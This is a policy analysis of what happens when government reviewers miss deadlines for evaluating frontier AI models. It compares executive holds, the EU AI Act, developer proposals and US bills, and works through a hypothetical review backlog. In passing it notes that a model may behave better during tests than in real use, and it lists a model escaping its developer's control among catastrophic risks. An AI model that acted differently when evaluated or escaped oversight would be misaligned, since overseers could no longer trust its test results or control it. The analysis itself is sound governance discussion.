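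Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it. An auditor's check of a company's controls also differs from an agency's test of a particular model before release. The agreement could shorten reviews by improving the evidence that developers hand over at the start, but its reported terms include no waiting period and give the government no role in approving a launch.

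On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that it has no statutory authority. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). These arrangements don't settle whether a model should be released if government testers are late.

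Meanwhile, companies have been delaying models themselves. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against unauthorized hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

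Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay is longer than the government's two holds combined. A developer that volunteers such a delay probably either loses less by waiting than companies often claim or thinks the danger justifies the loss. Anthropic might not accept the same delay from an agency, because it chose the length of this one, knows what work remains and can end the wait when it likes.

### The argument over de facto licensing

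Critics of different political leanings think the administration has created a licensing system while denying that it has done so. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made this argument on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Its author had predicted, when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary program would become compulsory in practice, and saw the two holds as confirmation.

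*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reached the same conclusion. It argues that the administration's steps, though none was licensing on its own, together amounted to licensing because officials now set the standards, choose who gets early access and decide when the public may use a model. Adam Conner, who runs the center's technology policy work, wrote *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, so the two articles shouldn't count as independent sources.

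Conner's main fear is abuse. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over a defense contract. In his article for the center, Conner warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through. He adds that in an election year, officials could give one party's national committee early access and refuse the other's. These cases are hypothetical, and he allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects that outsiders have no way to tell when the process is secret.

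The administration has said little publicly in reply. The order itself disclaims licensing, and on the day of the accord Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology. The most direct defense came from an unnamed source, who told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, not because it was taking a stricter approach in general. The source said officials wanted to be sure that companies with such powerful models had adequate safeguards.

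That is a good reason to review these models, but a licensing system that covers only the most dangerous products is still a licensing system. The critics have good evidence for June and July, when two developers in a row waited for official approval. They have less evidence for the months since, because the framework is secret and the government doesn't publish which models it has reviewed, how long the reviews took or what it decided. De Mooy wants this information published every year.

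The critics differ on the remedy. De Mooy accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable, but wants a maximum review period, after which a model would be released by default unless officials named a legal power to withhold it and stated their reasons. Conner would have Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The two proposals could be combined as a temporary hold that expires by default, and bills already before Congress would set a time limit in law.

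The Fable 5 case suggests that De Mooy's first condition would not restrain officials much by itself. The Commerce Department used a named legal power, yet it shut down a model for 19 days without an end date or any outside check. If the hold had been set to lapse, officials would have had to explain the jailbreak to a judge to get more time, and Anthropic could have argued that rival models were just as easy to misuse. The judge would have had to hear much of that evidence in secret and rule within days, which courts can do but seldom find easy on such a technical subject.

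## Legal texts: what AI laws, bills and proposals say about a missed deadline

Few AI laws or bills give an agency a fixed time to evaluate a model, so most don't need a rule for missed deadlines. The EU's AI Act and OpenAI's proposal for an American law both set such a deadline, and both let the company go ahead if the agency misses it. The EU applies this rule only to supervised trials, while OpenAI would apply it to the most capable models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, instead puts time limits on the government's power to stop a model, and a ban ends if officials run late.

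| Text | Trigger | Standstill | Clock | If officials are late | Power after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, real-world tests | A plan to test certain high-risk systems on real people | Yes | 30 days | Test may start, unless national law requires an actual authorization | Inspect, suspend or end the test |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²⁵ operations | No | Not stated | No approval is pending | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
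| OpenAI's blueprint | The "most capable" models; no figure stated | Until the evaluation or the deadline | Length not stated | Developer may release | CAISI can't block; developer stays liable for severe harm |
| Anthropic's framework | 10²⁵ operations and a large company | No | Not stated | No approval is pending | Fines, bans on further models, limits on existing ones |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 10²⁶ operations | Only under an emergency order | 45 days, then 90 | The order lapses | The same emergency orders |

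### Silence as approval in the EU AI Act

The AI Act uses tacit approval only for tests of high-risk AI systems on real people before the systems go on the market. Article 60 allows companies to run these tests for certain systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The company must send a testing plan to the national authority that enforces the Act. If the authority has not answered within 30 days, the plan counts as approved.

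Other conditions limit the harm such a test can do. Participants must generally give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test may last six months, and the company can extend it by up to six more. The authority can inspect the test without warning and suspend or end it. The case for release by default is therefore much the same as the case for the FDA's 30-day rule on drug trials.

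Where national law doesn't provide for tacit approval, the company must wait for explicit authorization. A company planning the same test in two countries could start on day 31 in one and still be waiting in the other. The Act also requires only an "answer" within 30 days and doesn't specify whether a letter requesting more documents counts. An authority short of time would have good reason to argue that it does, much as Frances Kelsey repeatedly declared the thalidomide file incomplete.

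The European Commission's proposal for what became the 2026 amendment would have allowed this route for AI in some regulated products, such as toys and lifts.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the EU "scrambled" to fit generative AI into the AI Act after ChatGPT appeared. Under the resulting rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations in training a model, or of learning that it will. The developer can release the model without approval and without waiting for a reply. The Commission can later evaluate the model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

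The Act therefore requires no approval for a model that might help someone build a weapon, although it does for a trial of hiring software, where the regulator's silence can count as approval. For such models, the Act relies on the Commission's power to act after release, which is little use once the developer has published the weights.

### Why OpenAI would let the model go

OpenAI wants a statutory deadline partly to protect *iterative deployment*, the practice of releasing a series of improved versions and learning from how people use each one. A slow evaluator would break that cycle. For the same reason, the company wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. It also objects to making CAISI a "single institutional gatekeeper".

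In exchange, the developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response, and would remain liable for severe harm. OpenAI would deal with the staffing problem by making evaluations compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. If Congress followed that order, missed deadlines should be rare at first, but they could become common if a budget cut or mass resignations later shrank the agency.

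Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, makes that weakness central to her reading of the blueprint. Under OpenAI's rule, she writes, "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest". A busy CAISI would let more models through unexamined, when caution would normally call for the opposite. Khan suggests either funding the agency well enough to keep up or giving it a time-limited extension when it runs late.

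She accepts that keeping a single government censor out of release decisions has real value, but she objects that OpenAI's substitutes come too late to prevent a catastrophe. A developer can still release a model after a warning is published, and a lawsuit over a biological attack can only follow the attack.

The harm from the missed deadline itself is less clear, because CAISI couldn't block the model's release even if it finished on time. If the developer releases on day 61, the public loses the completed findings, the recommended safeguards and the developer's reply to them. A 30-day extension would probably recover that information before release, but a developer that ignored it could still release on day 91. Khan's extension would therefore do the most good if developers usually followed CAISI's advice, or if Congress also gave someone the power to act on it.

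OpenAI's blueprint would also require federal agencies to ban frontier systems from government devices unless the systems had passed a recognized safety evaluation, though the company doesn't connect this rule to the deadline. A model that went on sale because CAISI ran late would presumably fail that condition, unless another recognized evaluator had tested it, so the developer couldn't sell it to the government. That looks like a penalty, even though OpenAI says there should be none, and it would give a developer with federal customers a reason to keep cooperating after release. The incentive would be much weaker for a company that gives its weights away.

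More staff wouldn't prevent every delay. Khan points out that there is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI treats both as central risks and wants CAISI to develop the measurements. Until it does, even evaluators with enough staff could reach the deadline without an accepted way to finish. A law could reduce this problem by publishing the list of tests that make up a complete evaluation and excluding research on new tests from the review period.

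The blueprint also does not specify when the review period starts or whether CAISI may pause it while a developer has yet to provide information. More seriously, it gives CAISI no explicit duty to finish a late evaluation after the model is released. The FTC's record with overdue merger reviews suggests that Congress would need to write that duty into the law.

### Anthropic's options

Anthropic's framework sets no review deadline because the agency would not evaluate each model before release. Developers would publish test results with each significantly more capable model, and a report on their overall risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would regularly assess those risks and publish a review. The agency would read these documents and look for violations.

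It would also be a violation if the evaluator had not had enough time or access to do the job properly. The agency's remedies could include fines and a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

Here a shortage of time would count against the developer, rather than in its favor as under OpenAI's plan. That gives the developer a reason to hand over a model early and answer questions quickly, as a penalty default should. The rule would be unfair if time ran short only because the evaluator had taken on too many clients, so a law would need to distinguish a developer that withheld access from an evaluator that was busy.

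Anthropic leaves policymakers to choose how much power the agency should have. In one version, the agency must sue to obtain any remedy. For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic would allow a faster lawsuit or provisional remedies that lapse unless a court upholds them. If the court didn't rule in time, a provisional remedy would lapse and the model could be released, even if the agency had met every deadline.

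Another version would bar the agency from relying on its own assessment of risk. If its staff discovered a dangerous ability that the independent evaluator had missed, they could challenge the evaluator's qualifications or access, but they could not use their own finding to seek a ban. This would protect developers from an official with a grudge, but it would also make the agency ignore some of the best evidence the government might have.

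In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that other safety advocates made the same complaint and that Anthropic said it would revise the bill. The June framework may therefore differ from the law Anthropic ends up supporting.

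### Emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders resemble Anthropic's provisional remedies but give the government more power and the courts less. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the bill in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the bill went to committee on 23 July.

The July text doesn't make a developer wait for government approval. A developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the time the model is released. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed *independent verification organization*, a private body that keeps checking whether their precautions are adequate.

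Most of the deadlines in this system apply to the companies. After an assessment, the developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will fix, and the verifier then has 7 days to judge the plan. The developer must report to the Commerce Department within 30 days of receiving the assessment. If it files that report a week late, it could owe up to $7 million.

The bill is more lenient with officials. It gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, but sets no consequence for missing that deadline. Until the government licenses a verifier, developers have none to hire.

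The Commerce Secretary can stop a model only by issuing an emergency order based on a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The threatened harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute to that harm in one of several listed ways, such as by helping with a weapon or escaping its developer's control. An order can cover development, internal use or release, and the Secretary can limit it to certain users or purposes.

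The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and must be supported by a written finding. The Secretary can renew a final order repeatedly, for up to 90 days at a time, as long as a new finding on current facts justifies each renewal.

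Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 May. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. If it asks on 11 May, the Secretary must rule by 10 June and has until 15 June to issue a final order. A final order issued on 15 June would run until 13 September.

If the Secretary misses the 10 June deadline, the provisional order stays in force for the moment, but no final order can follow until the ruling is done. If 15 June passes without a final order, the restriction ends and the developer may go ahead. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts have changed materially, so officials who run late lose the power to act on the same facts. The European Commission faces a similarly heavy penalty in merger cases.

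Another deadline in the same part of the bill favors the government if it is missed. A developer can ask the Secretary to lift an order early, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. The bill sets no consequence for a late answer, so the order stays in force until it expires as scheduled.

Courts may not review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. A federal court in Washington can then set aside the final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the restriction stays in force during the review unless the court suspends it. The July bill also lets the official who imposed a hold renew it, whereas a hold under Anthropic's provisional remedies ends if the court does nothing.

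### What an emergency order could and couldn't do

Emergency orders suit a known danger better than an unfinished evaluation. In the hypothetical case, where testers had found nothing alarming by day 60, a Secretary could hardly make an honest finding of imminent catastrophe, even provisionally. A law that relied on these orders would therefore allow the release of most models whose evaluations ran late. An official might be tempted to stretch the definition, since it includes risks that are "impending" and no court would ordinarily review the decision for up to 45 days.

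If the bill had been in force when the government acted in June 2026, a single provisional order could have covered the entire 19-day shutdown of Claude Fable 5. Officials would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the restriction, and send Congress a copy of the order within three days, which is much more than they did. But Anthropic might not have got its model back any sooner, because a ruling on its hearing request would not have been due for 30 days.

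Anthropic's defense, that rival models gave attackers just as much help, might have mattered more under the bill. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". The dispute would then have depended on whether the help was publicly available, which a hearing officer could test.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes these orders as the "exclusive means" by which any federal actor, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to overturn a restriction imposed on those grounds by any other means. The clause would offer less protection to a company that officials only ask to wait, as they asked OpenAI to do with GPT-5.6.

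The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with sensitive details removed. It doesn't require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, so the public might not hear about them. A model could be unavailable for six weeks while only the developer and some members of Congress know the official reason.

An order binds the developer and anyone who knowingly acts with the developer. The Secretary would have to issue the order before the developer publishes a model's weights to keep them private, so somebody would have to warn the Secretary in time. Verifiers must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of finding it, but a developer below the top tier need not have a licensed verifier. Such a developer might release its public risk report only on the day it publishes the weights.

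### Bills that would require permission first

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have put the burden on the developer before release. Mitt Romney introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 19 December 2024. It proposed a new review office in the Commerce Department for extreme risks such as biological and cyber attacks. The bill expired about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

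The U.S. Congress bill *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create a testing program to give lawmakers evidence for later regulation. The Energy Department would run it, according to the software-security company ObjectSecurity. Developers could not deploy covered high-compute models without meeting the program's obligations, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

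Under that bill, the effect of a late evaluation is unclear because the ban depends on whether the developer has complied. If complying means submitting the model and answering the department's questions, a developer that has done both may release the model while testers are still working, but if it means completing the evaluation, the developer must wait. A one-sentence definition of compliance would settle this. The U.S. Senate version gives the Energy Secretary 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, but that deadline doesn't apply to evaluations.

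Interest in stronger powers revived in autumn 2026. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care for AI companies. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that Congress had by early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July FRONTIER Act would have overridden them on several subjects.

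Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest towards licensing. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the bill on 3 December.

If a law requires approval, a developer must keep waiting when the regulator misses its deadline, unless another clause provides otherwise. A developer waiting for a license could at least ask a court to order a decision, which Executive Order 14409 doesn't allow.

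The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) introduced the SAFE AI Act in November, with Jacobs promising emergency authority for a "serious and immediate danger". A discussion draft followed within two weeks. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

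Those last two powers have different defaults when an evaluation is late. The model is released if the Secretary has to act to block it, and held if evaluators must first confirm that it meets the standards. A bill that contains both powers needs to specify which one applies while a model's tests are unfinished.

Placing evaluators inside companies might do more to prevent missed deadlines than either default. They could start work during training, so fewer tests would remain when the developer was ready to release. But a company could more easily befriend or mislead them, and testing every internal deployment would add to their workload.

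The SAFE draft would give the Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government could use its strongest power, stopping a model, without the evidence that the new evaluation system would provide.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the December proposals and contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the July version with her, has not formally joined the revised bill. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will expire, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, and the wording on deadlines could change.

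### Who would test the models, and who would pay

MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private verifiers, whereas SAFE relies on government staff. Khan doubts that private verification is necessary. The government uses outside assessors in other fields when there are too many products for officials to check, but she counts only about five frontier developers. Government testers would also avoid the conflict of interest of a company paying its own assessor. She says a mix of government and private verification could make sense if the workload grows, which may happen as companies produce more versions and use more models internally.

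Private verifiers could also run late. Khan writes that no real pool of qualified frontier auditors exists yet, and several regimes may soon draw on the few there are. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If the auditors have a backlog, developers could wait months for the assessment they need even if the agency always meets its own deadline. The July FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report each year on whether verifiers can meet demand, but this reporting would not relieve a shortage.

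A draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June, before the FRONTIER Act, would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is more than six times CAISI's present operating budget, and more than IFP thinks the center needs to do its whole job. At IFP's estimate of staff costs, the money would pay for about 285 technical employees if none of it went to computing.

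An authorization only permits the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year in a separate law. Khan adds that evaluations use fairly little computing power compared with training. At that level of funding, the larger costs would come from competing with AI companies for scarce experts and building secure computers for classified work. Special hiring rules could bring people in faster, but they would not by themselves close the pay gap.

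The July FRONTIER Act dropped the authorization. It didn't mention CAISI and assigned most of the work to the new Under Secretary, but gave the office no budget or special hiring powers. The private verifiers would do much of the testing, so the office might need fewer evaluators than CAISI. The office would still have to write three sets of rules in its first 180 days, license the verifiers, and read their reports.

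SAFE would need more public money. Placing 20 evaluators in each of five companies (a hypothetical number) would cost about $35 million a year at IFP's rate, more than twice CAISI's present budget. If Congress imposed the duty without funding it, evaluators would be left with unfinished tests, and the bill's default would apply in most cases.

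## A worked comparison: one flagged model under five default rules

The bills before Congress combine deadlines with many other powers, which makes it hard to see the effect of a default rule alone, so this comparison uses an invented scenario. The developer from the earlier example files a complete application for its flagged model. The agency has 60 days to evaluate it but, because of a backlog, will finish on day 100. The five versions of the law compared here differ only in what happens when the agency misses the 60-day deadline.

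| Default rule | Delay to general release | Unreviewed general use | Share of dangers found before general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic release | None | 40 days | 0% |
| Hold until decision | 40 days | None | 100% |
| One 30-day extension, then release | 30 days | 10 days | 75% |
| Limited access for vetted customers until the decision | 40 days | None, but 40 days of vetted use | 100% |
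| 45-day lapsing hold | 40 days | None | 100% |

The lapsing hold runs until day 105, so the review ends with five days to spare.

The last column covers only dangers that the unfinished tests would reveal. It assumes that these are equally likely to be found on any day from 60 to 100, and that officials can stop the model as soon as they find one. It also assumes that the agency keeps testing at the same pace after a release, though the FTC rarely seems to have kept up its merger reviews in this way.

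### If the model runs on the developer's servers

The developer can withdraw an online model when it fails a test, so the harm depends largely on how long people have been using it. Under automatic release, a dangerous model would be in use for 20 days on average before the agency found the problem. The 30-day extension cuts that average to a little over one day, because the agency would find most dangers before release and the rest within ten days after it. The extension therefore provides about 94 percent of the full hold's protection with 75 percent of its delay.

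Limited access lets some people benefit from the model in the meantime, and they may find faults that the agency's tests miss. In a co-written article for Lawfare, Frazier sees a similar purpose in the voluntary framework of June 2026, which gives developers a chance to patch weaknesses before public release. But somebody has to choose the customers. A bank on the list gets 40 days with a better model while its competitors wait, so companies would lobby hard for a place.

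### If the developer publishes the weights

Once weights are public, strangers have copies, so it hardly matters whether the agency finds a danger on day 91 or day 100. Under the 30-day extension, the agency would find a quarter of the dangers too late to act on them. If the first 30 days of waiting were worthwhile, the last ten probably are too, since each day has about the same downside and the same chance of revealing a problem. A fixed extension followed by release therefore makes little sense for weights when the agency is close to finishing.

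Limited access also has to work differently, because sending out the weights risks a leak. If the developer sent them to 300 vetted customers, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, there would be about a 26 percent chance of at least one leak. The developer could instead serve the model online to those customers until day 100 and then publish the weights. A small lab might have to rent servers, but 40 days of rental should cost much less than training the model did.

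### If the review takes 200 days

Now suppose two of the agency's biologists resign and the review slips to day 200. The table uses the same assumptions as before, except that the discoveries are spread evenly over 140 days instead of 40.

| Default rule | Delay to general release | Unreviewed general use | Share of dangers found before general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic release | None | 140 days | 0% |
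| Hold until decision | 140 days | None | 100% |
| One 30-day extension, then release | 30 days | 110 days | 21% |
| Limited access for vetted customers until the decision | 140 days | None, but 140 days of vetted use | 100% |
| 45-day lapsing hold, never renewed | 45 days | 95 days | 32% |
| 45-day lapsing hold, renewed three times | 140 days | None | 100% |

The single extension does badly here, though it looked good for an online model when the review was 40 days late. A dangerous model would be in use for about 43 days on average before the agency found the problem, compared with 70 under automatic release. With published weights, nearly four-fifths of the dangers would be released and could not be recalled.

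A rule that holds the model until the regulator decides fails in the opposite way. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing pre-approval, says that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. A 140-day wait would take up 31 to 46 percent of that time, and nothing in the rule would prevent another delay.

Limited access works better than the other rules if the model is online. The developer has some income and the public has some protection, though most customers still wait 140 days. The developer would probably press the agency to add more customers every month, and by day 200 a company email address might be enough to pass vetting. A cap on the number of customers would prevent that.

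The result under a lapsing hold depends on how hard the hold is to renew. To keep it in place until day 200, the agency would have to renew it on days 105, 150 and 195. If officials can renew it by signing a form, the hold is in practice open-ended. If they have to persuade a court, they may lose, and the developer could then publish the weights before anyone has finished testing them.

The July FRONTIER Act offers one way to make renewals demanding. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary would have to justify an emergency order if the developer asked for a hearing. A law on late reviews could put the same burden on the agency but set a lower standard than imminent catastrophe. Officials might have to list the unfinished tests, say when each will finish and explain what danger it could reveal. An agency that hadn't begun testing by day 105 would struggle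 to do this, which is a good reason to start the most important tests first.

### How AI models differ from drugs and mergers

The scenario assumes that the model stays the same for 100 days and that the agency knows how to test it. Both assumptions suit drugs better than AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the conditions that make drug approval workable. (Carpenter also led the disputed studies of FDA deadlines.) A drug is an identifiable molecule, and regulators know from long experience which parts of the body to check for harm, such as the liver. Trials provide large samples and are hard for companies to hide.

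An AI model's developer or a customer can change what the model does by training it further, or by building software around it that lets it carry out longer tasks. Regulators then have to decide whether it has become a new model and whether the earlier evidence still applies. Mergers rarely raise this problem, because the companies and their factories change little during a review.

The FDA has a partial answer for medical devices that contain AI. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer describes changes it may want to make and can later make them without a new authorization. Any change outside the plan goes back for review. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, presents this as the FDA's standout innovation.

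In the scenario, such a plan could let the developer fix a security flaw on day 70 without restarting the clock. The plan would be harder to write for a general-purpose model, because a small change might affect an ability that nobody thought to list. So it should probably set limits on how the changed model performs in tests, not on how much the developer retrains it.

The tests are also less settled. Carpenter and Ezell compare *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that regulators applied to financial companies. Before the 2008 crisis, those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI evaluators can likewise complete every test on their list and miss a danger they never imagined. A model may also behave better during a test than in use. The tables' 100 percent figures are therefore upper limits, and holding a model for an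 incomplete set of tests provides less safety than those figures suggest.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Drug regulation developed over most of a century, starting in 1906 with a law that let the government act only against products already on sale. They think AI regulators could learn from lighter rules first, but admit that a catastrophe might happen before regulators had learned enough. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable to approval and sets out preparations a government should make before applying it to frontier models.

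### Use inside the company during a hold

An AI developer can start using its model internally during a hold, whereas a drug company can't earn much from a drug it may not sell, and merging companies may not combine their businesses. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request. Employees might therefore be using a less restricted version than the one under review, and that version might have access to the company's code and be able to start training runs. Someone could also steal the weights. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with failed drugs, which mostly sit harmlessly on a shelf.

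The model can also help to build its successor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If it is roughly right, a hold keeps a model from customers but does little to slow the next one.

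A release deadline has no effect on a model that the company never plans to sell. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that economic and strategic incentives may soon lead developers to keep more systems for internal use only. OpenAI acknowledges in its blueprint that evaluations tied to release may not give governments enough visibility, and proposes that certified outside assessors also examine powerful internal systems at regular intervals.

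Legislators could extend the standstill to internal use, but an absolute ban would stop the developer from testing and repairing the model. They could instead allow safety work and forbid the developer from using the model for other research. Officials would find that distinction hard to enforce from outside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that nuclear regulators station inspectors at the plants, and an AI agency might need to do the same.

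### The case against any hold

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that slow approval kills people by keeping useful products from them. Its main example is the beta blocker propranolol, which the FDA approved three years after it reached Europe and did not approve for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay argues that because a general-purpose model has many more uses than a heart drug, a delay would slow progress across the whole economy.

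That is a strong argument against long waits, but the essay overstates it by comparing the life of an AI model with the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug. Most of those years go to research and trials before the review begins. The wait in the scenario is 40 days, which would leave nearly all of the model's useful life. The argument is much stronger for a wait of 140 days.

The essay also suggests that a drug-style approval rule might violate the First Amendment, because AI models produce speech. Courts have not settled how far that protection extends to models. If it applied in full, the choice of default could decide whether courts upheld the law. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a film censor must, within a brief fixed period, either license a film or go to court to stop it. A short hold that only a court could renew would come much closer to meeting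 that rule than a hold that lasts until the agency decides, which would be hard to defend.

### What a 90-day hold means at the current pace

How much a delay matters depends partly on how fast other models improve. METR tracks this with *time horizons*. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 110 days on tasks that mostly involve software.

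At that rate, the leading time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8 in 90 days. The best public models in the November estimates could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If the agency held a model at that level for 90 days, the developer would launch it against rival models that could handle tasks of about 48 hours. The leading time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.3 during the scenario's 40-day delay and 2.4 during the 140-day delay. A developer whose model could handle tasks a fifth longer than any rival's would lose its lead in about a month.

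This loss is smaller if the agency delays every developer equally, because their relative positions stay the same. It is greatest when the agency reviews one company's model late and a rival's on time, or when the rival is in a country without such a law. Legislators therefore have a reason to care about how evenly waiting times are spread, as well as their average length.

Test results can also lose value during a hold. The agency's findings about a particular set of weights remain true if nobody changes them, but comparisons with other models go out of date much faster. That matters under a law like the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't count help that is already publicly available. An ability that was unique on day 60 might be common by day 150, and the hold would then do little to protect people.

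The results are also less informative about the developer's next model. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In the scenario, the developer could have a successor ready before the agency finished on day 100. Evaluators would then be finishing a report on a model the developer might no longer want to sell. They could save time by reusing their test equipment for the successor, but they couldn't assume it would get the same results.

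Tests can also become so easy that they no longer distinguish one strong model from another. METR put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had nearly exhausted the available tasks. At the November doubling rate, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. METR has since added longer tasks. An AI agency would likewise have to keep writing harder tests while clearing its backlog.

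The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but one plausible kind of error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a 10 percent error in the doubling time, the horizons would grow by a factor of between about 1.7 and 1.9 over 90 days, which makes little difference here.

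It is less clear what a longer horizon means in practice. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at an 80 percent success rate, the horizon estimated from METR's measure was 33 times longer than the one OpenAI measured on its own work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models also remain weaker at tasks that need judgment, and METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful.

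A developer may therefore lose less business in 90 days than the factor of 1.8 suggests. The figure also isn't direct evidence about biological weapons, since the tasks mostly involve software. But it does show that an agency can't treat a three-month delay as a minor administrative matter.

### Supporting rules

Several other rules affect how often a default applies and how much damage it does. All of them have weaknesses that a developer or the agency could exploit.

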